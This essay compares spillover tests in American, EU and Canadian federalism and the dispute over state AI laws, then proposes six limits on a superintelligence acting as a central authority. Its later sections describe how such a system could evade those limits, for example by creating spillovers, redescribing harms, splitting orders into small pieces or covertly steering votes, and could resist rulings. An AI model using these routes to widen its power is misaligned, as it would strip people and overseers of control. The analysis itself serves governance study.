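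In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court considered a law that made most Americans buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Hospitals treat uninsured people who can't pay, and Congress had found that this spillover raised an insured family's premiums by more than $1,000 a year on average. Five Justices still concluded that the Commerce Clause did not allow the requirement, because Congress may regulate people engaged in commerce but may not force others to enter it. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that poor diets also raise everyone's medical costs, so by the government's logic Congress could order people to buy vegetables. But he and four other Justices upheld the penalty as a tax, so the law survived.

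Limits on aggregation therefore defeated two federal laws in these years. Congress soon got around one of those defeats, and in *NFIB* the federal government lost the argument about commerce but kept most of what it wanted. The limits also had little to do with how large a spillover was. Congress could regulate six cannabis plants but not a national pattern of violence against women. Justices who feared that arguments about effects would leave federal power without a limit did set one, but it is hard to defend as the point where effects become small.

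### Can the states solve it separately?

The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel proposed a different rule in *Collective Action Federalism* (2010). They argue that the framers gave Congress its list of powers mainly to handle problems that the states had failed to solve separately, such as defence and trade wars among themselves. They conclude that judges should ask whether the states face such a problem, instead of sorting activities into economic and non-economic ones.

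This explains *Lopez* better than the Court did. Texans bear most of the harm from guns in Texan schools, so Texas has a strong reason to prevent it, and it had already banned guns there. Ohio's gun policy doesn't stop Texas from acting. Labour standards look different. In *Schechter* the government said that states hesitated to require better pay because business might move to states that didn't. Each state might then want higher standards everywhere but be afraid to raise its own first. The Court replied that the economic merits of a centralized system were not its concern, but Cooter and Siegel would have treated them as the main issue.

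The rule is harder to apply to Filburn. If one state cut its wheat harvest alone, the price would rise a little for growers everywhere, and other states would plant more. Wheat states therefore faced a collective action problem, of the same kind that members of any cartel face. They couldn't keep the price high by acting separately, but that is a reason for central action only if the price should be high, and consumers may disagree that it should.

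The health insurance case raises the same difficulty. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thought the Commerce Clause did allow the insurance requirement, argued that a state offering generous coverage alone could attract sick people from its neighbours and drive away employers. Her argument is strong if the aim is universal coverage, but someone who doesn't share that aim will see states making different choices rather than failing to cooperate.

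### Subsidiarity in the European Union

The European Union wrote a test of inability into its treaties in the 1990s. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies outside the areas where only the Union may legislate. It allows the Union to act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

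The Union's best-known court defeat involved another rule. In 1998 the Union banned almost all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The treaties did not let it harmonize national laws solely to protect health, so it relied on its power to remove barriers to trade between member states. For example, if France bans cigarette advertisements and Germany allows them, German magazines that carry them may have trouble selling in France.

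Germany challenged the ban, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled it. The judges accepted that rules on magazines could help trade. But the directive also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and the ashtrays and parasols in hotels and cafés, and they saw no way that banning these would help trade. They added that a slight distortion of competition was not enough to justify the ban, since there would otherwise be practically no limit to what the Union could regulate. In 2003 the Union passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, and the Court later upheld it.

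The judges decided the tobacco case on the limits of the trade power, so they never ruled on subsidiarity. Thirty years after the principle entered the treaties, the Court of Justice had not annulled any act for breach of subsidiarity alone. In 1996, for example, the Court largely rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to a directive on working hours. It answered that once the member states' ministers had found it necessary to harmonize worker protection, doing so required action across the Union.

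Gareth Davies, a scholar of EU law, criticized this kind of reasoning in 2006. He argued that when judges apply subsidiarity, they take the Union's goal for granted and consider only who should carry it out. If the goal is for every country to have the same rule, no country can achieve it alone. The judges don't consider whether the goal is worth the loss to countries that would prefer their own rules. Davies thought courts should weigh the Union's goal against that loss, which is closer to Oates's comparison of the harm from spillovers with the harm from a uniform policy.

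National parliaments can also object before a law passes. Each has two votes, and if enough of them complain within eight weeks that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the European Commission has to review its proposal. Officials call this a yellow card. It normally takes a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice. Parliaments issued three yellow cards in the first seven years after the procedure began in 2009.

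| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the right to strike (2012) | 19 of 54 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it, but denied any breach of subsidiarity |
| A European public prosecutor (2013) | 18 of 56 | 14 | The Commission kept it, and 20 member states went ahead in 2017 |
| Pay for workers posted abroad (2016) | 22 of 56 | 19 | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

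The procedure lets the Commission judge complaints about its own proposals, and it did not agree in any of the three cases that it had breached the principle. It may have been right about posted workers, who by definition cross a border. Most of the objections came from central and eastern European countries whose firms sent workers west and would have had to pay them more. Their parliaments had a real interest in the law, but they were probably objecting more to its content than to the level of government making it.

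### Provincial inability in Canada

Canada's parliament may legislate for "Peace, Order, and good Government" on matters that the constitution doesn't assign to the provinces. Courts have read this to include matters of national concern, and their main problem has been keeping that category from covering almost everything. In 1976 the Supreme Court of Canada considered national wage and price controls. Inflation plainly affected everyone in the country, but most of the judges thought it was too broad to count as a matter of national concern, because a power over inflation would reach into nearly everything the provinces do. The Court still upheld the controls as an emergency measure.

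The modern test comes from *R. v. Crown Zellerbach* (1988). A logging company had dumped dredged wood waste in a cove off Vancouver Island, within the waters of British Columbia, without the required federal permit. Nobody had shown that the waste drifted anywhere or hurt marine life. The Court upheld the federal law by four votes to three and set out two requirements. The matter must be distinct, with boundaries clear enough to separate it from the ordinary business of the provinces, and the effect on provincial power must be one that a federation can tolerate. To help decide whether a matter is distinct, judges apply the test of provincial inability, in which they consider what would happen to people outside a province if it failed to deal with its own part of the problem.

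The majority thought that marine pollution passed the test because sea water differs from fresh water and the boundary between provincial and federal waters is hard to see. Justice Gérard La Forest dissented because Parliament had banned dumping that might never affect anyone outside the province. He accepted that Parliament could control pollution that crossed a boundary, but not that it could therefore control all dumping at sea.

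In 2021 the Court applied a stricter version of the test to carbon dioxide. A federal law set a minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions and imposed it only in provinces whose own schemes fell short. Three provinces objected, and six of the nine judges upheld the law. They described its subject narrowly, as minimum national standards for the price, and not as climate change or the environment. They also required evidence of provincial inability, which has three parts:

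1. The provinces cannot pass the law themselves, either separately or together.
2. If one province stays out, the scheme could fail in the others.
3. A province that doesn't act does grave harm to people outside it.

Provinces could each price carbon and agree on a common minimum, but no province could bind itself to stay in the agreement. A province that left could undo the others' reductions, and most of the resulting harm would fall outside its borders. The third part matters most for the numbered argument. It concerns harm to other people, so a province's refusal to share the central government's goal is not enough to satisfy it.

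Justice Russell Brown, dissenting, thought this narrow description of the subject limited Parliament less than it seemed to, because Parliament could describe almost any provincial subject as a matter of minimum national standards. The ruling settled only who could set a price, and in 2025 a new federal government dropped the consumer fuel charge.

Two years after the carbon ruling, the Court considered the Impact Assessment Act, under which federal officials reviewed large projects such as mines and motorways. Five of the seven judges found most of the scheme unconstitutional in 2023. Parliament may regulate a project's effects on matters within its power, such as fisheries. But the Act let officials review a project because of such an effect and then refuse the whole project on wider grounds of public interest. The Act also defined federal effects too broadly, since it included any environmental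 change in another province, however slight. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 so that several provisions now cover only "non-negligible" changes instead of all changes. The federal government also agreed to drop its review of Highway 413, a motorway Ontario wanted to build near Toronto.

Canadian courts have accepted only a few subjects as national concerns, including aviation, the region around the capital and marine pollution. They have shown more restraint than American courts did between 1937 and 1995, though the Canadian parliament can often reach the same result through other powers, such as its power over criminal law.

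### Pigs, trains and state AI laws

The cases so far concern effects that might give the centre power. Effects might also take power from a local unit, if a state could not pass a law with large consequences elsewhere. Pork producers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to apply a rule of this type in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Court took up in 2022. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small stalls. Californians eat 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and the producers relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Commerce Clause itself blocks some state laws even when Congress has done nothing.

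All nine Justices rejected the producers' main argument, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "many (maybe most)" state laws affect behaviour in other states. Income taxes lead some people to move, and environmental rules influence where firms build factories. If such effects made a law void, states could hardly legislate. The doctrine is mainly aimed at states that favour their own businesses, and California had treated its own farmers the same as out-of-state farmers.

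Second, the producers argued that the law's burden on trade far exceeded its benefits. The Justices split oddly on this argument, as the Court's official summary of *Ross* helps to show.

| Justices | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it against the benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

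The producers needed a majority of Justices to answer yes to both questions. Five Justices answered yes to the first and six to the second, but only four answered yes to both, so California won. A challenger might do better with stronger evidence of a burden, or against a law whose benefits are easier to compare with its costs.

This matters for the dispute over state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against them. According to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order's premise is that a "patchwork" of state rules holds back innovation more than a light national standard would, particularly for new companies. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump said at the signing that firms could not cope with 50 approvals from 50 states, and that one hostile state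 would be enough to stop them. It also reports that at least 38 states already had laws on matters such as transparency and bias.

In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over these laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes an internal memo that lists three grounds for suing: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that the attorney general may add any other theory she thinks appropriate.

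The states' defenders describe much more local effects. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, spoke of protecting children from chatbots and acting against scammers who use AI. He also said that the president has no authority to challenge state AI laws unless Congress acts, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from spending money on the order.

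After *Ross*, the government can't win just by showing that a Colorado rule raises costs for a company in Texas. It would have a better chance if it relied on some older cases in which the Court struck down state rules on train lengths and truck mudflaps. A truck can't change its mudflaps at every border, so one state's rule can disrupt traffic across the country. Gorsuch distinguished these cases by remarking that pigs "are not trucks or trains". A state rule on how chatbots talk to children there seems more like the pork rule in *Ross*, since a company can often treat users in different states differently. A rule on how to train the underlying model is more like the mudflap rule, because few companies could afford to train a separate model for each state.

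A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives takes roughly this approach. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Cooter and Siegel's test gives this some support, because if a dangerous model escapes control in a state with weak rules, people in every other state are exposed, and none of those states could have prevented it alone.

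But that argument supports a federal minimum, like Canada's carbon price, which would still let states set stricter rules. Only the other spillover, the cost that strict states impose on companies elsewhere, supports a federal maximum. The executive order relies on the second spillover and leaves out the first. Comparing the two requires evidence that neither the order's talk of a patchwork nor Weiser's list of local harms provides.

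The question is unsettled, but the political fight over state AI laws is already under way. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that a federal proposal in July 2026 named a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed. By late November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has overridden state law for uniformity before, for example on airline fares, and could do so here. According to Mondaq, the task force is trying to reach the same result without a statute, and its creation alone doesn't displace any state law.

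### Why some rules held

Judges rarely stopped the central government when it only had to show that an activity had a real effect. The government's lawyers in *Lopez* could plausibly link a gun to the national economy through a series of effects, much as Harcourt found that every side in arguments about vice could claim harm. Once courts also counted the combined effects of similar acts, hardly any activity was too small for the central government to regulate.

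Limits on aggregating effects did restrain the centre, but they also made courts ignore some large effects. A test of whether local units are unable to handle a problem is easier to justify, because it leaves them the problems they can handle. But it restrains the centre only if judges measure local failure by something other than the centre's own goal. The European and Canadian tests look similar as written, but Canadian judges require proof that a province's inaction gravely harms outsiders. When European judges considered rules on working hours, it was enough that no country could achieve the centre's goal of harmonization by itself.

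In the tobacco and impact assessment cases, the requirement that a law address the effect used to justify it mattered as much as either of these. The Union had power over barriers to trade, and Canada's parliament had power over fisheries, but both lost because they had used a real effect to control things that had little to do with it, such as hotel ashtrays or the general merits of a mine. A court that enforces this requirement can accept that nearly everything has effects elsewhere and still leave most of a decision with whoever already held it.

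None of these rules could have worked if the centre had judged its own case, as the Commission does after a yellow card. But an independent court may not be enough, since the Court of Justice is independent and has hardly used subsidiarity. Who picks the judges doesn't seem to matter much either. National governments choose the members of the Court of Justice. The centre chooses the judges in the United States (the president and Senate) and Canada (the federal government), yet those courts were, if anything, more willing to rule against it on these questions. Three systems are too few to prove much, and the American Court applied its strictest limits on Congress only until 1937, when a president with a large majority was threatening to change its membership.

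## Limits on a superintelligence that applies a spillover test

The governments in these cases often lacked good evidence, and judges could sometimes catch them overreaching. A superintelligence that deferred to people's collective choices would be a stronger central authority. Oates's theorem would provide little reason to limit it, because the theorem assumes that a central authority provides the same thing everywhere, and a superintelligence could give every town something different. It could also trace effects that no court has had to consider.

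Such a centre may never exist. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists several possible outcomes of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can). In one of them, not much happens, because bottlenecks hold back further progress and competitors soon catch up. But if a very capable centre did arise, the word "significant" in the spillover test would have to provide nearly all the restraint on it.

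### Why "detectable" is the wrong threshold

Officials often treat an effect as significant once they can detect it. This works while detection is hard. Researchers comparing two groups of 1,000 people have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which for men's height is about 9 millimetres. With four billion people in each group, they would have the same chance of detecting a height difference of four thousandths of a millimetre.

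If the centre could act on any detectable effect, it would gain power whenever it bought better sensors, even if nobody changed their behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) met the same difficulty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* when they tried to define an AI that changes the world very little. They point out that, physically, everything an AI does or doesn't do has some effect on the whole future. They considered calling an AI's impact low if nobody could later tell whether it had been switched on, but an observer with unlimited reasoning power and complete information might always be able to tell.

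Better prediction causes a similar problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of this, and she wins. They don't want to count the breakfast as a large impact, since many other small things could have swung the result, so they propose counting only changes that the AI could have predicted. They add that an AI's poor predictions make it easier to exclude such effects. An AI that could foresee how the apricots would affect his vote would have to count the breakfast.

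A superintelligence can also create spillovers and then claim the right to manage them. Suppose ten towns each have their own well, and a superintelligence connects the wells because shared reserves save water. Every town then pays a tenth of the total cost. A town that wasted $100 of water used to bear the whole loss, but now it bears $10 and the other nine towns bear $90. Lawn watering in one town now affects the others, so under the test the superintelligence may decide about it for all ten. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a system that can spot links between policy areas has a built-in incentive to widen its remit in the name of coordination. A fair test would ignore spillovers the superintelligence created, unless the towns had agreed to them and could still disconnect.

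### Reasons for local choice that don't depend on a weak centre

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes sure you end up with at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned almost all of it yourself, but the AI would have made up a larger shortfall too. He compares this with an AI that gives you $1 million and then leaves you alone.

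| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up | Total if the AI gives you $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The top-up may be only $250, but it makes your work irrelevant to how much you end up with, whereas with the larger gift any further money still depends on your work. A town could keep all its votes and still lose control in the same way. If its residents vote to close a road to traffic, and the centre quietly adjusts signals elsewhere until just as many cars reach the shops, the vote may have changed nothing the residents cared about.

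Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might do better to provide improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to learn and use, as engineers do with gravity. He draws on the legal practice of following precedent even when a judge could think of a slightly better ruling, which lets people plan. A reader replied that rules good enough to improve the world might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them, in which case people would still be living under an alien mind.

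Running one's own life has value even if the centre is knowledgeable and unselfish. Rost makes this point about communities, which may prefer to govern themselves even when a higher level would get better results. But the value varies greatly between decisions. Almost everyone would feel less free if the centre chose their spouse, but hardly anyone would if it chose the voltage of their electricity.

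Local choice also protects people if the superintelligence's values are slightly wrong. Suppose each of 100 towns has a 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake, independently of the others, while a superintelligence deciding for all of them has a 1% chance. On average, local choice leads to ten ruined towns and central choice to one. But the chance that every town is ruined is 1 in 10^100 under local choice and 1 in 100 under central choice. If the mistake is permanent, it may be worth accepting more small disasters to make losing every town far less likely.

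This protection works only if towns judge for themselves. If all 100 councils followed the same AI adviser, they could fail together without having given up any formal power. The protection is also unnecessary if "benevolent" means that the centre is certain to have the right values. But nobody knows how to guarantee that, so the argument probably still holds in practice.

A third benefit of local choice is that places can learn from one another. Suppose ten towns try ten ways of running a school, and each result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The average result would be about 50, but the best would typically be about 91, and the other nine towns could then copy the best method. Nozick valued this kind of trial and error because he doubted that anyone could design the best community from scratch. A superintelligence weakens the argument, since it might predict the results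 without a trial. It could also assign a different method to each town, so people would learn the same lessons without the towns having any choice.

### The price of leaving people alone

Someone who cares mainly about welfare can reply that people die because of mistakes made under self-government, and that many of them had no say. Suppose 1,000 towns run their own waterworks, and in each town a mistake kills one child every ten years. That is 100 children a year. If a superintelligence could run all the waterworks without these mistakes, anyone who wants the towns to keep control has to explain why local control matters more than the lives of 100 children a year, most of whom are too young to care who manages the water.

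If the superintelligence can advise the towns, and 95% of them take good advice and stop making the mistake, local control leads to five deaths a year instead of 100. Five deaths a year is still a lot to accept for local control of waterworks. But most people would accept worse results to keep control of decisions such as whom to marry or what to believe, and they could still get advice if they wanted it.

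Rost calls the argument from better outcomes the strongest case for AI governance, but he objects that people need an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are better. If the system understands better than anyone how its targets relate to people's values, nobody may be able to check whether those targets are right. This problem is serious for claims that a whole community is flourishing, but much less so in the water case, because any town can count child deaths.

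### Utopias with a small centre

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a framework for utopias. People would form communities around whatever ideals they liked, and nobody could force others to join or stop them from leaving. A central authority would protect this arrangement but would not impose a vision of the good life.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which like-minded groups settle new islands under a united government called UniGov. People who want strict sexual morals and people who want none can each have their own island. Alexander distinguishes a strict harm principle, which covers little beyond violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. He thinks the loose version would revive all the old fights over how other people live.

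UniGov still intervenes in many ways. It forbids war between communities and stops them from emitting carbon that threatens others. It prevents anyone from broadcasting to a community that doesn't want to listen, and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave their community. Some children might not know that they could leave, so UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities. It may also tax people who move to a place with expensive schools and leave once their children have grown up.

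Alexander says that UniGov does very little, yet it has a teacher for every child and an army to enforce its rules. Each duty has a sensible reason, but together they suggest that a central authority with no ideals of its own can still become large just by handling spillovers and protecting people's ability to leave.

Leaving can replace some of these duties but not others, because nobody can leave the atmosphere. The blog post *exit voice and empire* (2014) describes the attractions of "exit", which is fast and peaceful, over "voice", which involves persuading people, building coalitions and sometimes coercing the losers. But Alexander accepts that there is no empty archipelago to move to, and notes that few Americans move even to another state for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and family where they are.

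Some writers on AI have imagined a centre like this. Bostrom points out that a singleton, his term for a single power at the top of the world, could still contain many different independent groups. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once people no longer need it. He wouldn't program this in directly, just as he wouldn't directly program the background rules in his 2004 proposal.

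In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) put less weight on separate territories. They describe society as a patchwork in which norms differ by context but people share ways of learning, adapting and resolving conflict. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that these shared methods can be better or worse, just as a quilt can be well or badly stitched whatever its pattern. They mainly want to stop conflicts from escalating until society breaks apart.

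### Six limits

These proposals all need some rule for when the centre may step in. The arguments and court cases so far suggest six limits on a superintelligence that applies a spillover test:

1. **Minimum size.** The centre may not act on an effect that does less than a fixed amount of harm.
2. **Kinds of effect.** Some effects, such as offence at how others live, don't count at any size.
3. **Restricted aggregation.** The centre may add up only acts that contribute to the same harm in the same way.
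4. **Local inability.** The centre must prove that local units can't solve the problem, separately or together.
5. **Least intrusive remedy.** The centre must use the mildest measure that would work.
6. **Independent judge.** Someone other than the system that would gain power decides whether it has met the other conditions.

A minimum size for spillovers keeps trivial ones, such as the stranger's late letter, from justifying a global decision. If the minimum were $1 million of harm to outsiders a year, the centre couldn't act on the bypass alone, since its carbon does $185,000 of damage a year in the earlier example. But that damage comes to $5.55 million over 30 years, so a centre that could choose the period could reach the minimum without finding any new harm. A minimum per person would be worse, because even if it were only $1, an act could cost humanity almost $8 billion without reaching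 it.

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make smallness precise enough to program. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u measures how well it does its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts against it. They compare the world with the AI switched on to one in which a chance fault stops it from starting. To ignore the positions of atoms, they describe each world by millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any particular combination of these facts.

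This version can miss an enormous change. Suppose the list contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each independent of the others and as likely to be true as false, and an AI raises the probability of every one to 90%. Even the most likely combination still has a probability below 1 in 10^45, so R is practically zero. Adding up the changes across all combinations would detect this change. But the sum would also be close to its maximum if an AI moved each of a billion such probabilities by only a tenth of a percentage point, which might not matter to anyone.

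Choosing μ is also hard. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI did nothing, then reduce it gradually. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million harmless reductions, the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still describes a formal definition of low impact as elusive. Even a good definition would restrain only the AI's own actions. It wouldn't settle which of the town's effects are large enough to give the AI a reason to act.

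The limit on kinds of effect would stop the centre from deciding about pink walls and disliked religions. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, offers a possible basis for such a limit. He thinks utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, meaning something like a membrane between a living system and its surroundings, such as a person's skin or the fence around a family's yard. Under such a limit, the centre might count only effects that cross somebody's boundary.

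A superintelligence could evade such a filter by redescribing the effect. People who hate their neighbours' religion may have higher blood pressure when they think about it, and a superintelligence with good sensors could measure this and classify it as a physical injury. The filter would therefore have to exclude any effect that reaches people only through their disapproval, even if the disapproval affects their bodies.

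Under restricted aggregation, the centre can add one ton of carbon dioxide to another, but it can't treat divorce, late nights and bad schools as a single harm to productivity. A centre could still evade this limit by defining "the same harm" broadly, or by dividing its own interference into small pieces. If each new order removes 1% of what a town can still decide for itself, 70 orders leave it with less than half. So the people enforcing the limit should add up the centre's orders as well as the towns' harms. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar risk in a series of AIs that each have a low impact but together change a great deal. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others produce, but call this a patch, not a general solution.

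Local inability is the limit most likely to stop constraining a centre as it becomes more capable. Rost argues that if "unable" means only that the centre would do better, a system that is better at nearly everything would almost always meet the condition. He describes three ways its authority would then spread. Legislatures might hand over one subject after another because the system had done well with the last. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because its intervention worked. Or it might exploit the unclear boundaries between policy areas. He thinks the first calls for a constitution that is hard to change, the second for crisis procedures agreed in advance, and the third for an independent body that rules on boundaries.

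Central control can also create the inability that is used to justify it. After 20 years of perfect water supplied by the centre, nobody in the town may remember how to run a waterworks. Yudkowsky makes a related point about parents who help their children so much that the children never become strong. A better test would be whether the town could run its water supply adequately with the superintelligence's advice and tools, judged by a standard that the centre hadn't set.

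The least intrusive remedy would usually be information, compensation, a charge or a limit on one harmful effect, and rarely a command. Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes an AI that helps people cooperate across their differences, a role that might not involve commands at all. But the remedy that looks mildest could be the most controlling when a superintelligence uses it. If it can write a letter that reliably changes how a council votes, the councillors may have less control than if it gave them an order, which they would at least notice and could object to. Intrusiveness should be judged by how much the result still depends on what people decide, as it was in the example of the $250 gift.

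### Who could judge?

An independent judge makes the other limits harder to evade, but Rost explains why judging independently gets harder as the gap in ability grows. A central bank that explains itself poorly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. If one check is weak, the others may hold. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on whether people can evaluate what it is doing, so they are likely to fail together.

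One answer is to leave a decision with the local unit whenever the judge can't follow the argument for moving it. The superintelligence would then gain nothing by making arguments the judge can't understand, but it would sometimes lose when it was right. A second AI could help the judge, but only if it didn't share the first one's mistakes, and two systems with similar training might well share them.

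Time limits would also help. The research organization Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making any new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A shorter post with nearly the same title, *how to make the future better*, suggests that major new institutions should lapse unless people reauthorize them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led project that began under interim agreements and built the first global network of communications satellites.

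Ancient Rome limited its dictators to six months in office. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who resolved a military crisis in 16 days and then resigned. He adds that emergency powers tend to persist when the people who granted them can no longer monitor the holder or impose consequences. A vote on whether to reauthorize a superintelligence would do little to constrain it if the town's hospitals and water supply had come to depend on it.

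The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic worry in his online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. He argued that even an AI that follows everyone's wishes does so in a way its builders chose, and that many people would regard building it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that somebody who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as somebody who takes it all. That seems right, but the other people may still want to oversee the division, just as they may want to oversee whoever appoints an AI to judge spillovers.

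All six limits also assume that the superintelligence will obey a ruling against it, so they can't make an uncooperative one safe. Rost observes that a system that obeyed would be accepting constraints it could overcome, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that it would obey.

### Four cases

The limits are easier to compare when a single centre has to apply them all. Suppose the minimum size is $1 million a year of expected harm to outsiders. The facts in these four cases are invented:

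- A town bans AI tutors. Its 2,000 children will each earn $1,000 a year less as adults, and a quarter of that would have gone in taxes to people elsewhere.
- A laboratory makes a pathogen that spreads easily between people. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it escapes and kills 10 million.
- Ten districts have data centres that each warm a shared river by 0.3°C. If the total rises above 2°C, fish die and downstream towns lose $5 million a year.
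- A community of 1,000 people has a custom that offends 100 million outsiders, each of whom would pay $1 a year to stop it. The members would give up the custom for $10,000 a year each.

| Limit | AI tutors | Pathogen | River | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Blocks action | Allows it | Blocks it for one data centre | Allows it |
| Kinds of effect | Blocks action | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |
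| Restricted aggregation | Blocks adding up all lost productivity | Not needed | Allows adding up the heat | No other acts to add |
| Local inability | Blocks action | Allows it | Blocks it unless talks fail | Unclear |
| Least intrusive remedy | Advice | Inspection, or a ban on this work | A limit on heat | Keeping the custom out of outsiders' view |
| Independent judge | Normal review | Review after an emergency order | Must not depend on the data centres | Must not answer to the offended majority |

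The town's ban on AI tutors looks like an easy case. Outsiders lose $500,000 a year in taxes, which is less than the minimum, and they had no obvious right to taxes on money that the children never earned. The town can also end the ban at any time. So under each of the limits, the centre should only offer advice.

But the limits protect the town from the centre, and most of the loss falls on the town's children, who had no vote on the ban. Together they lose $1.5 million a year after tax. A spillover test doesn't count their loss because they live in the town. If each child is treated as a separate local unit, the town's decision spills over onto all 2,000 of them. UniGov would probably make sure that the children knew about tutors and could leave when they were older, but that follows from a view about children's rights, which the six limits don't include.

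The laboratory is the strongest case for central action. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, even though there is about a 99% chance that nothing will happen in the first ten years. A centre that considered only the most likely outcome would leave the laboratory alone. Other places can't fully protect themselves, so some outside control is needed even if the local government is very competent. The centre could inspect this kind of laboratory or stop this experiment without taking over the rest of the town's affairs.

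Waiting for the judge could take too long, because an epidemic could start before the hearing. One compromise is to let the superintelligence halt the work for 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless the judge approved it. Rost's worry about crises still applies, because a judge frightened of the pathogen may approve almost anything. The evidence that the work is dangerous could also show others how to repeat it, so the judge might have to hear it in secret, which would make the ruling harder for the public to check.

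In the river case, the minimum size and restricted aggregation lead to opposite results if the centre considers the data centres one at a time. One data centre raises the river's temperature by 0.3°C and kills no fish, but all ten together raise it by 3°C, which does kill fish. Their heat contributes to the same harm in the same way, so the centre should add it up before applying the minimum size. If it applied the minimum first, no district's data centre would meet it, even though together they kill the fish.

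The centre should still wait if the districts can solve the problem together. If each cuts its warming to 0.2°C, the total is 2°C and the fish survive. The districts could agree on this through a committee like those on some Brazilian rivers. But if nine districts make the cut and one refuses, the total is 2.1°C, so a single refusal would defeat the agreement and prove that the districts can't solve the problem themselves. Even then, the centre would only need to limit each district to 0.2°C, and the districts could decide for themselves whether to build cooling towers or run fewer machines.

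A superintelligence would be a poor judge of this case because it might be running in those data centres. It could lose computing power if the districts cut their heat, or gain control of its own power supply if it took charge of the river. Either interest would be a reason for someone else to decide.

A centre has to filter out the kinds of effect that don't count before it measures anything, as the example of the community's custom shows. The offended outsiders would pay $100 million a year to stop the custom, ten times what its members would accept to give it up, so the harm is far above the minimum. It may also meet the inability test, depending on which problem local units have to solve, because the members could stop tomorrow but the outsiders can't make them. The filter excludes the offence altogether, whatever the results of those tests.

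A superintelligence that defers to collective choices would make things worse for the community. If humanity votes to suppress the custom, 100 million offended people can outvote 1,000, and the superintelligence will carry out the result. To protect the community, the limits have to bind the voters as well as the superintelligence, and a judge whom the same majority could dismiss would provide little protection.

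The mildest remedy might be to keep the custom away from people who hate it. Langlois (2022), in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*, calls intangible externalities "moralisms" and compares social institutions to modular systems, in which each part hides its inner workings from the others. UniGov does something similar when it stops one community from broadcasting to another. The offended outsiders might still object, since many will mind that the custom exists even if they never have to see it.

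The approach of Leibo and colleagues may help the community and its critics find terms on which they can live together. But a centre that aimed only to prevent conflict would have a reason to side with whoever was readier to fight. Outsiders could then get the custom banned by threatening violence over it, even though the community needs protection most when its opponents are angriest.

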